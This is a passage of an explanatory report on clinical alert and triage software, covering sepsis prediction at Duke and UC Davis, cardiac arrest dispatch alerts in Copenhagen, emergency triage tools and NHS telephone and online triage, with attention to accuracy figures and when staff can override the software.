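Duke later stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. It also had the rapid response nurse phone the bedside nurse directly about unfinished treatment, instead of relaying the message through a charge nurse. These changes follow the Tavistock principle of handling a problem close to where it arises, and Duke could make them because it owned the software and employed the nurses. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and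 trainees.

Many of the nurses liked the role and took pride in it, and one preferred it to walking around the unit dealing with urgent problems. But the role also meant extra work, and this problem is not unique to Duke. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) lists additional labour and disrupted workflows among eleven recurring problems, in a framework based on fieldwork, workshops and 22 earlier studies.

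It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch saved lives. Hao reported a dramatic fall in sepsis deaths, but based this on anecdotes from managers and clinicians. The hospital's evaluation compared patients before and after the launch. The team had considered randomising patients, but because so few nurses used the tool, their training would probably have affected the comparison group's care too. According to a research summary by Royer (2020), Elish and Watkins also wondered whether the regular phone calls had improved care by reminding physicians about sepsis. One physician described waiting for the call and imagining the Sepsis Watch people "looking down on me". If the reminders were what helped, a less accurate model might have worked nearly as well.

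### When the alert starts the protocol

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who later criticised the BioButton sensor, was sure the hospital's system was wrong to flag one of her patients for sepsis. She had worked with cancer patients for 15 years and thought the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. Such a mistake is plausible because leukaemia disturbs the white blood cell count, which clinicians also use as a sign of sepsis.

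Under the hospital's rules, a nurse whose patient was flagged had to follow the sepsis protocol unless the attending doctor gave her permission to override the algorithm. This comes from passages of the Journal's story quoted in *Do You Trust AI With Your Health Care* (2023), an article on PJ Media, a conservative commentary site. The account is Beebe's own, and as a union representative she has a position to defend in the wider dispute over AI in nursing.

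University of California Health, which includes UC Davis, says a clinician stays involved throughout to review the technology's accuracy. It was describing AI in nursing generally, not replying to Beebe. Her story is consistent with that description, since she did review the alert, but she could not act on her conclusion without someone else's approval.

Adam Hart faced a similar rule in Nevada when he refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient. MeriTalk reported that the US senator Ed Markey has spoken of nurses who need permission from a supervisor "three floors away". Neither account shows how many hospitals work this way.

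Under both the UC Davis rule and the Duke workflow, a nurse contacts a physician, who decides what to do. At Duke, the patient gets no sepsis treatment based on an alert until the physician agrees to it, whereas at UC Davis the protocol goes ahead unless the physician agrees to stop it. If the physician is busy for two hours, a Duke patient with sepsis may lose two hours of treatment, while a UC Davis patient without sepsis may undergo unnecessary tests and treatment. Which of these is worse depends largely on how often the alerts are right.

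### How accurate the alerts are

Hospitals widely use a sepsis model from Epic, a health records company. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external test of the model's first version on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so a nurse who relied on the alerts would have responded mostly to false alarms and still missed most of the real cases.

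In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. It appears considerably better at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The area under the ROC curve, the measure on which CHARTwatch scored 0.76, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, the model produced many alerts, and most were false.

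How many depends on how one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) assessed the second version in two ways:

| | Counted once per hospital stay | Counted at every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | About 6 | About 24 |

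The left-hand column shows whether patients who get sepsis tend to have high scores at some point in their stay, which a hospital's data team might want to know. The right-hand column is closer to what a nurse wants to know during a shift, which is whether the current score means that sepsis is coming. A vendor could honestly quote the 0.86, but ward staff would still find the system unbearable if they had to phone someone at every high score. Limits on repeat messages, like CHARTwatch's 48 hours of silence, would reduce the burden.

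None of these figures measures survival. The better evidence on that comes from other systems. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reported lower mortality after an emergency department introduced an alert that went to nurses, who chose whether to tell a physician. The nurses passed on about 55% of alerts, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics on time. The nurses' judgement may deserve credit for this, but they probably passed on the alerts for patients who looked sickest, and physicians would have treated some of those patients quickly anyway.

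A randomised study provides firmer evidence, although it tested a general warning of deterioration, not a sepsis alert. The system, CONCERN, analyses how nurses document their patients, along with the rest of the record, and shows a green, yellow or red score every hour. In nearly 60,000 patients at two health systems, it cut the risk of death by 35.6% and the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often and write more down, so the score reflects some of her worry and shows it to people who have not met the patient. The study excluded oncology units, so it did not test the system on patients like Beebe's.

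Sepsis Watch itself has performed fairly well at other hospitals. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that researchers validated the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) calls its performance across health systems strong and still uncommon. Elish had told Hao that building the tool for one emergency department was a key to its success. The newer results suggest that the model can work without being tailored to each site. They do not show whether the phone calls can too, since a hospital that copies the software does not get the nurses who learned when to call.

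### The case for a binding protocol

A hospital has good reasons to make its sepsis protocol compulsory. Before Sepsis Watch, only 62% of emergency patients with sepsis at Duke received antibiotics within three hours, and 51% received all three early steps that the hospital tracked. Duke's clinicians thought that most failures came from poor follow-up after someone had recognised sepsis. A rule that starts the steps automatically addresses that problem.

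Staff also dismiss true alarms. A Duke nurse said that physicians sometimes declined to treat because the patient's vital signs were stable, even though the prediction was meant to let them act before the signs became unstable. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications from Duke's earlier pop-up, and some of those were probably correct. An experienced nurse who is sure that a patient does not have sepsis may be mistaken, so Beebe's confidence alone is not enough to show that the rule was bad.

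Before the new system arrived, 8.9% of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis died in hospital. If each hour of delay really causes a 4% relative rise in mortality, a three-hour delay would raise that rate to about 10%. Avoiding the delay would save roughly one life for every 90 patients with sepsis. At Duke's alert threshold, one red card in five is for a patient who has sepsis, so about 360 patients without sepsis would go through the protocol along with those 90.

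Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the protocol requires staff to do to the 360. A prompt examination and a blood test would be a small burden for saving a life. Giving each of them unnecessary antibiotics would be a larger one, and rapid fluids could kill someone with failing kidneys. The calculation also assumes the 4% is accurate, although it comes from observational comparisons. Patients treated late may differ from those treated early in ways that also affect survival.

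*Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes*, by Sharma, summarises a study of one health system in which staff followed SEP-1's required steps more often after reporting began, but mortality did not fall. Late antibiotics are associated with more deaths, but they explain only a small fraction of the cases in which hospitals fail the measure. In Physician's Weekly, the physicians Michael Klompas and Chanu Rhee write that supporters say the programme has led hospitals to adopt protocols that save lives, while critics say its rigid requirements and timelines have caused overtreatment.

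So the argument from delay supports making somebody look at the patient quickly. It gives much weaker support for fixing the treatment in advance, or for stopping the bedside nurse from pausing treatment while she finds a doctor. Duke's workflow already requires the nurse to call and the physician to answer, without requiring either to treat. Its weak point is the wait for the physician, which a hospital could shorten by naming a second doctor to phone after, say, 15 minutes.

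### Who could override

The five conditions for a real override apply to different people in the two hospitals, because at Duke a physician accepts or rejects the alert, while at UC Davis a nurse has to carry out the protocol.

| Condition | Emergency physician at Duke | Bedside nurse at UC Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the output | Yes, by phone, for high-risk patients | Yes |
| Has independent information | Yes, can examine the patient | Yes, is caring for the patient |
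| Has time | One call, often at a bad moment | Has to reach a physician first |
| Is permitted to refuse | Yes | Only with the physician's approval |
| Is not punished for refusing | Probably, though some feared lawsuits | Uncertain |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. The Journal's story raised the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who override an algorithm and turn out to be wrong, and a nurse who does not know the answer has reason to comply. Physicians at Duke were formally free to say no, but the hospital also sent weekly reports on treatment compliance to a committee and the nurses, and planned reports on individual patients for the staff involved. Several physicians had asked for that kind of feedback because they wanted to learn which cases they had missed, but the same reports can make it uncomfortable to say no.

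The first row also has a gap. One Duke physician had at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. A physician who is used to the calls might be reassured when none comes.

Duke's main advantage is that the person with the authority can also examine the patient. At UC Davis, Beebe had the bedside knowledge, but the physician had the power to stop the protocol. Duke achieved this by giving the decision to physicians, however, and its rapid response nurses have less independent information than Beebe had and no more authority. The emergency department in the 2024 study went further than either hospital by letting nurses decide which alerts a physician needed to hear about. Nurses there can stop true alarms as well as false ones, while Duke's nurses can stop neither. If a Duke nurse thinks a physician was wrong to dismiss a red card, she can keep watching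 the chart and phone again.

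## Emergency calls and emergency-department triage

At UC Davis, a nurse needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen could ignore a cardiac arrest alert without asking anyone, and a randomised trial measured the alerts' effect under those conditions. Triage software in American emergency departments likewise shows nurses a recommendation they can decline.

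### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When a person's heart stops outside hospital, survival can depend on a bystander starting chest compressions within minutes. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description before she can explain what to do. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software intended to help dispatchers recognise arrests at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls.

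The software converted speech to text and, every second, estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers who accepted the alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. Dispatchers could instead ignore the alert and continue the call.

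Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the software logged the time of the alert without displaying it. The main analysis covered 654 calls about cardiac arrests confirmed in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. It excluded, among others, repeat calls and calls where someone had started resuscitation before ringing.

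| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from a drop in recognition of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

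Yet the software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, 85.0% compared with 77.5% across all the calls it processed. In the group that saw the alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged on their screens. For the other arrests, the software was about 20 seconds faster.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had apparently not complied with the alerts, and the timing supports this. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it, compared with 22 seconds in the group whose alerts were hidden. The alerts therefore hardly sped up recognition, even if they influenced some dispatchers.

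The dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% were false. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 56% of the time. They also could not infer much from the absence of an alert, because the trial withheld half of the alerts and downtime kept the software from processing a quarter of all calls. Some dispatchers may not have noticed an alert while questioning a frightened caller.

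The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses it as an example of a medical tool without explanations. A dispatcher could not tell whether an alert came from a description of the patient's breathing or from a misheard word. Reasons might have made the true alerts more convincing, but she would have had to read them with a caller on the line. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues write that a plausible explanation can make clinicians more confident without making them right more often.

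Another possibility is that the alerts helped slightly and the trial was too small to detect it. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. The 90.5% was higher than their overall rate of 77.5%, probably because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and many of those were easy for dispatchers to recognise too.

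Recognising an arrest is also only one step towards resuscitation. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93% of arrests but began resuscitation instructions in only 65% of the calls. About 5% of callers could not reach the patient, which explains little of the gap, and a better alert would not have closed the rest because dispatchers had already recognised those arrests.

Staff sometimes do respond to alerts that they are free to ignore. The review by Saleem and colleagues includes a study of software that analyses electrocardiograms and messages physicians' phones when it detects a heart attack. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases detected, was 0.93 for the type of heart attack that most urgently needs a blocked artery reopened. A score that high means that at least 87% of those alerts were right. After the hospital introduced the system,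 the time from arrival to treatment of the artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes, although major cardiac events over the following year did not fall significantly. The comparison with Copenhagen is loose because a physician can check an electrocardiogram in seconds, whereas a dispatcher has to rely on someone else's description.

A service could respond to the Copenhagen result by making the alerts binding. If dispatchers had accepted every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls, a 2.7% increase in ambulance dispatches, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have lived and who else needed the physicians in those vehicles, neither of which the trial measured.

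A narrower rule would require dispatchers to ask again about breathing after each alert but let them decide how to respond. Duke has a similar arrangement, in which staff must discuss an alert but need not treat the patient. The Copenhagen trial did not test such a rule. Dispatchers in the trial could ignore the alerts, and patients did not fare measurably worse than with no alerts, but the service got little or none of the benefit expected from the software's accuracy.

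### A dispatch desk in Wales

The Copenhagen researchers had an accurate model before they found out how dispatchers would use it. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) instead studied a specialist dispatch desk in Cwmbran, Wales, to see where software might help before anyone built it. They cite the Copenhagen trial as a case of an impressive algorithm that failed to improve decisions. Three of the five authors belong to the service they studied.

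The Welsh ambulance service takes nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. Two people at the specialist desk, a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator, search these calls for the few patients who need an intensive care team at the scene. They send a team about 15 times a day, by helicopter or by road. A patient they miss still gets an ordinary ambulance but not the specialist treatment. If they send a team too readily, it may be unavailable for someone who needs it more.

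A researcher spent more than 50 hours at the desk, including five shift handovers, and a similar amount of time in meetings and discussions with staff. The researcher also took structured notes on 22 hours of work across day and night shifts, classifying each exchange by who was talking and why. The ethical approval required the researcher to sit where the screens were unreadable, so these notes cover conversation better than computer use.

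Staff spoke to each other or to someone outside the desk about once every two minutes. Most often they updated each other on the general situation, such as which team would soon be free, usually before the other person asked. Between these exchanges they made three main decisions about each call.

| Decision | What staff have to go on | Would software help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to open the call | One line with a code, a place and a few words | Probably, as a simple score in the list |
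| Whether to investigate further | The call-taker's detailed notes | Doubtful |
| Whether to send a team | What people at the scene report, plus weather and available teams | Staff thought not |

Deciding whether to open a call is hard mainly because there are so many calls. On a busy day the list can hold 250, fewer than 50 of which fit on the screen, and their order keeps changing. When both staff members are occupied with teams in the field, nobody may look at the list for half an hour. Software could score every call from data already in the list. Staff could also correct a small sample of these scores each shift, though doing the same for the later decisions would take far too long.

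By the time staff consider sending a team, much of what they know is not in any database, such as which crew has an equipment problem and which hospital is short of capacity. They also listen to the background of a call. If they hear a baby crying while someone reports a choking child, they ask whether the baby is the patient. After a road accident, they might ask how far the cyclist was from the van. Staff doubted that software could ask such questions quickly enough, and they expected its explanations to be wordy and awkward to challenge.

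Staff also thought they could meaningfully oversee a proposal to send a team only if they had reviewed the information from the scene themselves. By then they would have done most of the work, much like Ephrath's operators.

Training a model for the last decision would be difficult. Service records show whether a team gave critical care after it arrived, but they do not distinguish a patient who died before treatment from one who never needed the team. They also contain little about patients who might have benefited from a team but were not sent one. The right decision also changes with the workload, because a call worth opening on a quiet morning may not be worth the time when four teams are out.

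An earlier attempt to help with the first decision, which did not use AI, had failed. The service let ordinary call-takers flag cases that might interest the specialists. They flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, so the specialists had another list to check without any benefit. The service eventually removed the function.

The study did not test a score, which could fail in the same way. Its conclusions depend heavily on what staff said they would accept, and clinicians may prefer to keep software away from the decision they value most. Still, the researchers asked where the work was difficult before they chose the technology, as the Tavistock method recommends, and the design they favour leaves the dispatch decision with someone who has independent information.

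Even a small score could shift some authority, though. Staff now open more than half of all calls, but if they came to rely on the score, they might stop opening the ones at the bottom of the list. Even a clinician with full power over dispatch cannot send a team to a patient whose call she has not seen. The service could watch for this by having someone open a random sample of low-scoring calls.

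### How nurses and software set an urgency level

An emergency-department nurse can see the patient, so she has better grounds than a dispatcher for disagreeing with software. Many American departments use the Emergency Severity Index. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes it as a scale from 1 to 5 that nurses apply when patients arrive.

The nurse first decides whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment. If so, the patient is level 1. Level 2 is for patients who are at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous medicines. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

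TriageGO, a commercial triage tool, uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees fitted to earlier patients' records. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes how such tools use a patient's vital signs, complaint and medical history to produce a recommendation, which appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse then assigns the triage level.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) evaluated the tool at three emergency departments. The medical blog iatroX reports that the study covered 174,648 visits. With the tool, staff identified 83.1% of critical care patients, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to an initial care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

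Of every 100 patients who needed critical care, staff identified about 4 more and still missed about 17. The study did not randomise patients, so changes in staffing or patient mix could account for some of the improvement. Patients who reached a care area sooner also did not necessarily see a doctor sooner.

These figures describe nurses and software together. The software may have corrected the nurses' triage levels, or the nurses may have assessed patients more carefully because a recommendation was on the screen. JikGuard reports that nurses with the tool were more attentive to patients who would need admission, surgery or intensive care, which fits either explanation. The best evidence on the value of refusing recommendations would be a count of how often nurse and software were each right when they disagreed. A high rate of agreement would not settle the question, since nurses might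 agree because the advice was good or because they had stopped checking it. Laboratory experiments can better separate these two reasons because researchers can plant wrong advice.

Taylor also co-wrote *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the tool's finances. Three of its eight authors, including the first, work for Danaher Diagnostics, part of a company that sells medical technology. Confirmation from a group without such commercial ties would carry more weight, though the ties do not make the results wrong.

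### Does the nurse's judgement add anything?

A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York offers some evidence that nurses' judgment may not improve a model's predictions of who will need a bed. More than 500 nurses assessed patients over two months and nearly 50,000 visits. Adding their predictions to those of a model trained on more than a million earlier visits did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

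Forecasting admission is different from triage. A patient with a mild stroke and one with a persistent infection may both be admitted, but the stroke patient cannot wait. An average over 50,000 visits can also hide a few cases in which the nurse saw something missing from the record. The result still suggests that nurses should not routinely overrule a forecast of this kind on a hunch.

The case for letting nurses reject the software's advice gets stronger as a model ages. At an Australian emergency department, software that predicted admission from triage notes was 83% accurate in earlier testing but 74% in daily use, according to Saleem and colleagues. A tool that helped staff decide which COVID-19 patients to admit also became less accurate once in use. Only three of 20 studies in the review reported any plan for updating or maintaining the model. Requiring nurses to follow the software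 could therefore bind them to a tool whose accuracy nobody is checking.

Being free to reject a tool's advice helps staff less if they cannot interpret its output. At 12 Australian emergency departments that used a tool for patients with chest pain, researchers found that residents and interns had the most trouble interpreting the output. These junior doctors are also likely to find it harder than a senior physician to defend a decision that goes against the software's advice.

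### What it costs to refuse

Saleem and colleagues found 18 studies with information on implementation. Ten emphasised that software should support clinicians and not replace them, and only three described tools in full operation. The review calls override mechanisms essential safeguards, but the studies contain far more information about how people can override the software than about whether they were right to do so.

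Some designs require users to give a reason for overriding an alert. At one hospital, an alert appeared when physicians ordered scans that scored poorly against guidelines, and the system had a structured way to document an override. Dealing with an alert took 24 seconds on average. Physicians changed their order because of an alert's suggestion in only 0.1% of all imaging orders. That denominator includes orders that triggered no alert, so it understates how often alerts led to changes, but the hospital was clearly interrupting physicians a good deal for very few changes.

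A 24-second delay is a minor nuisance when ordering a scan, but in Copenhagen it would have exceeded the software's 20-second lead over the dispatchers. Making dispatchers justify each rejected alert during the call could lose the time the alert was supposed to save. Since most alerts were false, the dispatchers would usually be justifying a correct decision.

Another design is an "emergency medical exception", which lets the clinician bypass the software's advice. The review cites different studies for this design in its text and in one of its tables, so the design's origin is unclear. Using the exception presumably takes very little time, though there is no measurement of this. However, the clinician loses the advice for some of the sickest patients, and a hospital that records only the bypass will not learn whether the advice was wrong or the clinician was in a hurry.

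An interface that makes it easy to accept suggestions can also hide the effort of rejecting them. At one emergency department, software suggested standard terms for the patient's main complaint, and the nurse remained responsible for the entry. The average number of keystrokes fell from 11.6 to 0.6. The right term was among the software's top five suggestions about 76% of the time. A nurse who rejects all the suggestions presumably has to type about as much as before, so on a busy shift she may settle for a term that is nearly right.

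| Design | How the user refuses | Cost to the user | What the hospital can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alert | Carries on with the call | None | That she ignored it, but not why |
| Suggested complaint | Types her own term | Roughly 11 keystrokes | Which term she preferred |
| Documented override of a scan alert | Records a reason | About 24 seconds per alert | Her stated reason |
| Emergency exception | Bypasses the advice | Not measured, probably small | Little beyond the fact of the bypass |

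Designs that are easiest on the user tend to produce the least information. Saleem and colleagues want hospitals to monitor how often staff accept or override advice, by patient group and clinician seniority, because uneven rates could show that a model works badly for some patients or that junior staff defer to it too much. But these records can add to the paperwork and performance reviews that nurses reported in the Black Book survey.

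Hospitals could avoid most of this by separating the refusal from the explanation. The nurse or dispatcher would decline the advice with one action, and someone would later compare a sample of disagreements with what happened to the patients. Wilson and colleagues consider it feasible to give feedback on a few such cases per shift for the Welsh desk's first decision. The review should also include cases where staff accepted the advice, since an error that both the nurse and the software made will not show up as a disagreement.

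## Telephone and online triage in the NHS

The dispatchers in Copenhagen and the triage nurses in American emergency departments could reject the software's advice because they were dealing with the patient themselves. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has changed who deals with patients when they first ask for help. In the early 2000s, nurses guided by software answered its national advice line. Call handlers without clinical training now answer calls to its successor, NHS 111. At some family doctors' practices, software assesses a patient's written request and offers an appointment before any staff member has read the request.

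### Nurses and software at NHS Direct

Nurses staffed NHS Direct, a 24-hour telephone line for England and Wales. They used the Clinical Assessment System (CAS), an expert system (software that applies specialists' knowledge as a set of rules). CAS helped the nurse assess the caller's problem and recommended where the caller should go for care. According to *Knowledge, technology and nursing* (Hanlon, Strangleman and colleagues, 2005), the service aimed to give the same standard of advice whatever the time, the place or the nurse's background.

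Managers intended CAS to standardise and control the nurse's conversation with the caller. *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) found that nurses departed from this design in practice. Hanlon and colleagues wrote that nurses put practice and experience first and treated the software and its protocols as tools.

Nurses had to use the CAS software, and some management policies also required them to follow its recommendation. But they learned to steer the software to the recommendation they thought was right. For example, a nurse who was worried by the sound of a caller's breathing could record the answer that led to a faster referral. The record would then show that she had followed the software's recommendation, when she had in effect overridden it. Over time, nurses also absorbed the script as their own knowledge, so even they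 might have struggled to say whether a decision was theirs or the software's.

This informal authority let nurses adapt to the caller, but it also made the advice less predictable. O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003), in *NHS Direct*, gave 119 scenarios to nurses at four call centres that used different software. The scenarios came from real ambulance calls with the lowest priority rating. Agreement between the centres was only "fair", with a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The nurses sent 21% to 31% of the cases back to the ambulance service, depending on the software.

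The nurses and the software both differed between centres, so the test could not show which of them caused the disagreement. A single national system would remove any disagreement caused by the software, and managers could reduce any caused by the nurses by enforcing the recommendations more strictly. Either change would make the advice more consistent but would not necessarily make it more accurate. None of the four systems combined high sensitivity with high specificity for referrals to accident and emergency departments (A&E), so each either missed many callers who needed to go or sent many who did not.

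### Call handlers and NHS Pathways

NHS 111 is England's largest national triage service. It uses NHS Pathways, a set of deterministic algorithms, so the same answers always lead to the same result. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as structured and largely linear.

A call starts with questions to rule out a life-threatening emergency. The handler then asks about the main symptom, and each answer determines the next question until the software recommends a type of service and how soon the caller needs it. Clinicians take over some calls and, unlike the handler, can use their own training to interpret the caller's symptoms.

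The handler still has some discretion, because the software works only from the answers she enters. If a caller says her chest feels "tight, but not really painful", the handler has to decide how to answer a question about pain. A nurse would better understand how much the answer mattered and could ask something that was not in the script. Rejecting the final recommendation on medical grounds also takes clinical knowledge, so that kind of override helps only callers who reach a clinician. The people who write NHS Pathways, however, can change the result for every caller who gives a particular answer.

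Shaw and colleagues note that these systems may send patients to a higher level of care than they need, as a precaution when information is limited. A nurse can sometimes resolve a doubt with one more question, whereas a script must already include a rule for it. Staffing and rules should therefore be chosen together. A service that replaces nurses with handlers probably needs more cautious rules, and much of the resulting extra work falls on ambulance crews and emergency departments. Shaw and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure demand on other services as well as accuracy.

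A Norwegian project shows how software could support a nurse on the phone without scripting the call. *Human-Driven Clinical Assessments* describes a system that Berge, Guribye and colleagues designed with triage nurses. It suggests topics, keeps track of the symptoms already discussed, and subtly marks dangerous combinations, which the nurse can explore or leave. They argue that this serves people with dementia, learning difficulties or mental health conditions better than an automated service. However, the design requires a nurse on every call, and the paper reports no patient outcomes.

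### How a written request reaches a clinician

For most non-urgent problems, patients in England contact a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor. Practices have long had an "8am rush", in which patients phone as soon as the lines open because the first callers get the day's appointments. According to amcunningham72's *Digital Triage in General Practice*, NHS England committed more than £240 million in May 2023 to a plan to replace this queue with structured requests that practices sort throughout the day.

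Patient Safety Learning reports that 99% of English GP practices have adopted online forms. In an autumn 2025 survey, 43.3% of people had last contacted their practice online and 40.5% by phone (Kirby and Jones, 2025, *More people contact their GP surgery online than on the phone*).

A doctor can still make the triage decision. At Wilmslow Health Centre, the on-call GP rates each request red for an appointment in the same session, amber for one within a week or two, or green for the next routine slot. The patient gets a link to book only after the GP has rated the request, as the BMA's *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023) explains. Patients who cannot use the online form can phone, and staff fill it in for them.

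Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated software that suggests this kind of rating, as part of an NHS-funded project. (Wilson also led the later study of the Welsh dispatch desk.) A request passes through several hands:

1. The patient, or a relative or carer, chooses one of about 100 questionnaires and completes it.
2. The software applies clinical rules to the answers and suggests a team, a type of contact (such as a phone call or a visit) and an urgency. A separate program compares any free text with a list of worrying phrases and can raise the urgency.
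3. A member of staff approves all three suggestions with one click, or changes them individually.
4. Someone, often another person, agrees a time with the patient and enters the booking.
5. The patient sees or speaks to a member of the chosen team, who may have had no part in the earlier steps.

The third step gives staff clear authority over each request, but the practices differed in who exercised it. In some busy practices, doctors took turns in a central triage team, so they sometimes dealt with the results of their own decisions. The composite miners in Durham were in a similar position when they rotated between shifts. Other practices assigned triage to clinical staff who were not doctors, or to administrators with clinical support. Administrators can reject a suggestion as easily as doctors can, but they have less medical knowledge to help them decide when to do so.

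The software did not explain its suggestions to the person deciding whether to click. Because it followed fixed rules, an auditor could replay a request after an incident and find the rule responsible, but that was too late to inform the decision.

### What surprised the evaluators

Rewording the urgency labels had one of the largest effects. To prepare for the software, the practices replaced eight time-based labels, such as 24 hours or two weeks, with three descriptive ones: urgent, soon and routine. The share of patients at each level of urgency shifted significantly, even though each old label had a new equivalent and no algorithm influenced the decisions.

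Whoever chose the new labels had therefore changed how practices sorted patients without judging any requests. The finding also shows a weakness of before-and-after studies, because if the practices had introduced the labels and the suggestions on the same day, the evaluators could easily have attributed the effect of the wording to the software.

The software also acted on requests that the developer meant it to skip. Its search for worrying phrases covered every request, including reviews of long-term conditions and patients' replies to questions from the practice. The software sometimes gave no suggestion for a new problem because the answers contained too little clear information, so staff could not assume that a request without a suggestion was routine. The developer updated some questionnaires before full deployment but did not add the new versions to the suggestion software because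 of the testing burden.

The developer had assumed that other practices could work like the busy ones that helped with the early design. Adopting the new workflow took too much effort for many of them, and at some sites the evaluators struggled to find anyone using it. Other practices received more online requests than they could handle and closed the form after a short period or a set number of requests, so patients who came later got no online triage, however urgent their problem was.

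Wilson and colleagues found that practices might save time, depending on how they had worked before, but found no evidence that triage became more or less accurate. They had no independent record of the right decision for each patient, so they could compare patterns of decisions but not count mistakes. There were also anecdotal reports that some patients had to put in more effort to get an appointment.

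### Booking before anyone reads the request

Smart Triage, from the British company Rapid Health, removes the approval step for most patients. The patient answers a structured questionnaire, the software assigns a pathway and an urgency, and the patient chooses from the matching appointments. Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* explains that practices set this up by linking their existing slots to the software's possible outcomes. Some practices create dedicated slots to control the numbers more closely.

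The supplier and others market the product as AI, but *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (Suwar, 2024) describes it as customisable rules with no machine learning. Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled components" that operate within clinicians' protocols and locally agreed rules. For decision authority, whether the product uses rules or machine learning matters less than whether anyone checks the result, since either can send a patient to the wrong place.

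The best-known results come from the Groves Medical Centre, a large practice in Surrey and south-west London that introduced the system in October 2023. Unity Insights carried out the evaluation, and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS innovation body, paid for it. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) reported these figures, which cover the period to February 2024:

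| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a pre-bookable appointment | 11 days | 3 days |
| Requests for a same-day appointment | Over 62% | 19% |
| Requests made by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Length of a GP appointment | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

The system allocated 91% of appointments without intervention by staff or clinicians. Phone calls at peak hours fell by 47%, and the practice provided 8% more appointments per working day without hiring anyone.

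These are large changes, and the practice achieved them over a winter, when demand is high. But the evaluation compares one practice before and after it changed several things at once. The shorter wait applies only to pre-bookable appointments, and a practice that reserves fewer slots for same-day use has more to book in advance. That alone would shorten the wait somewhat, even if the software sorted patients no better than the receptionists had.

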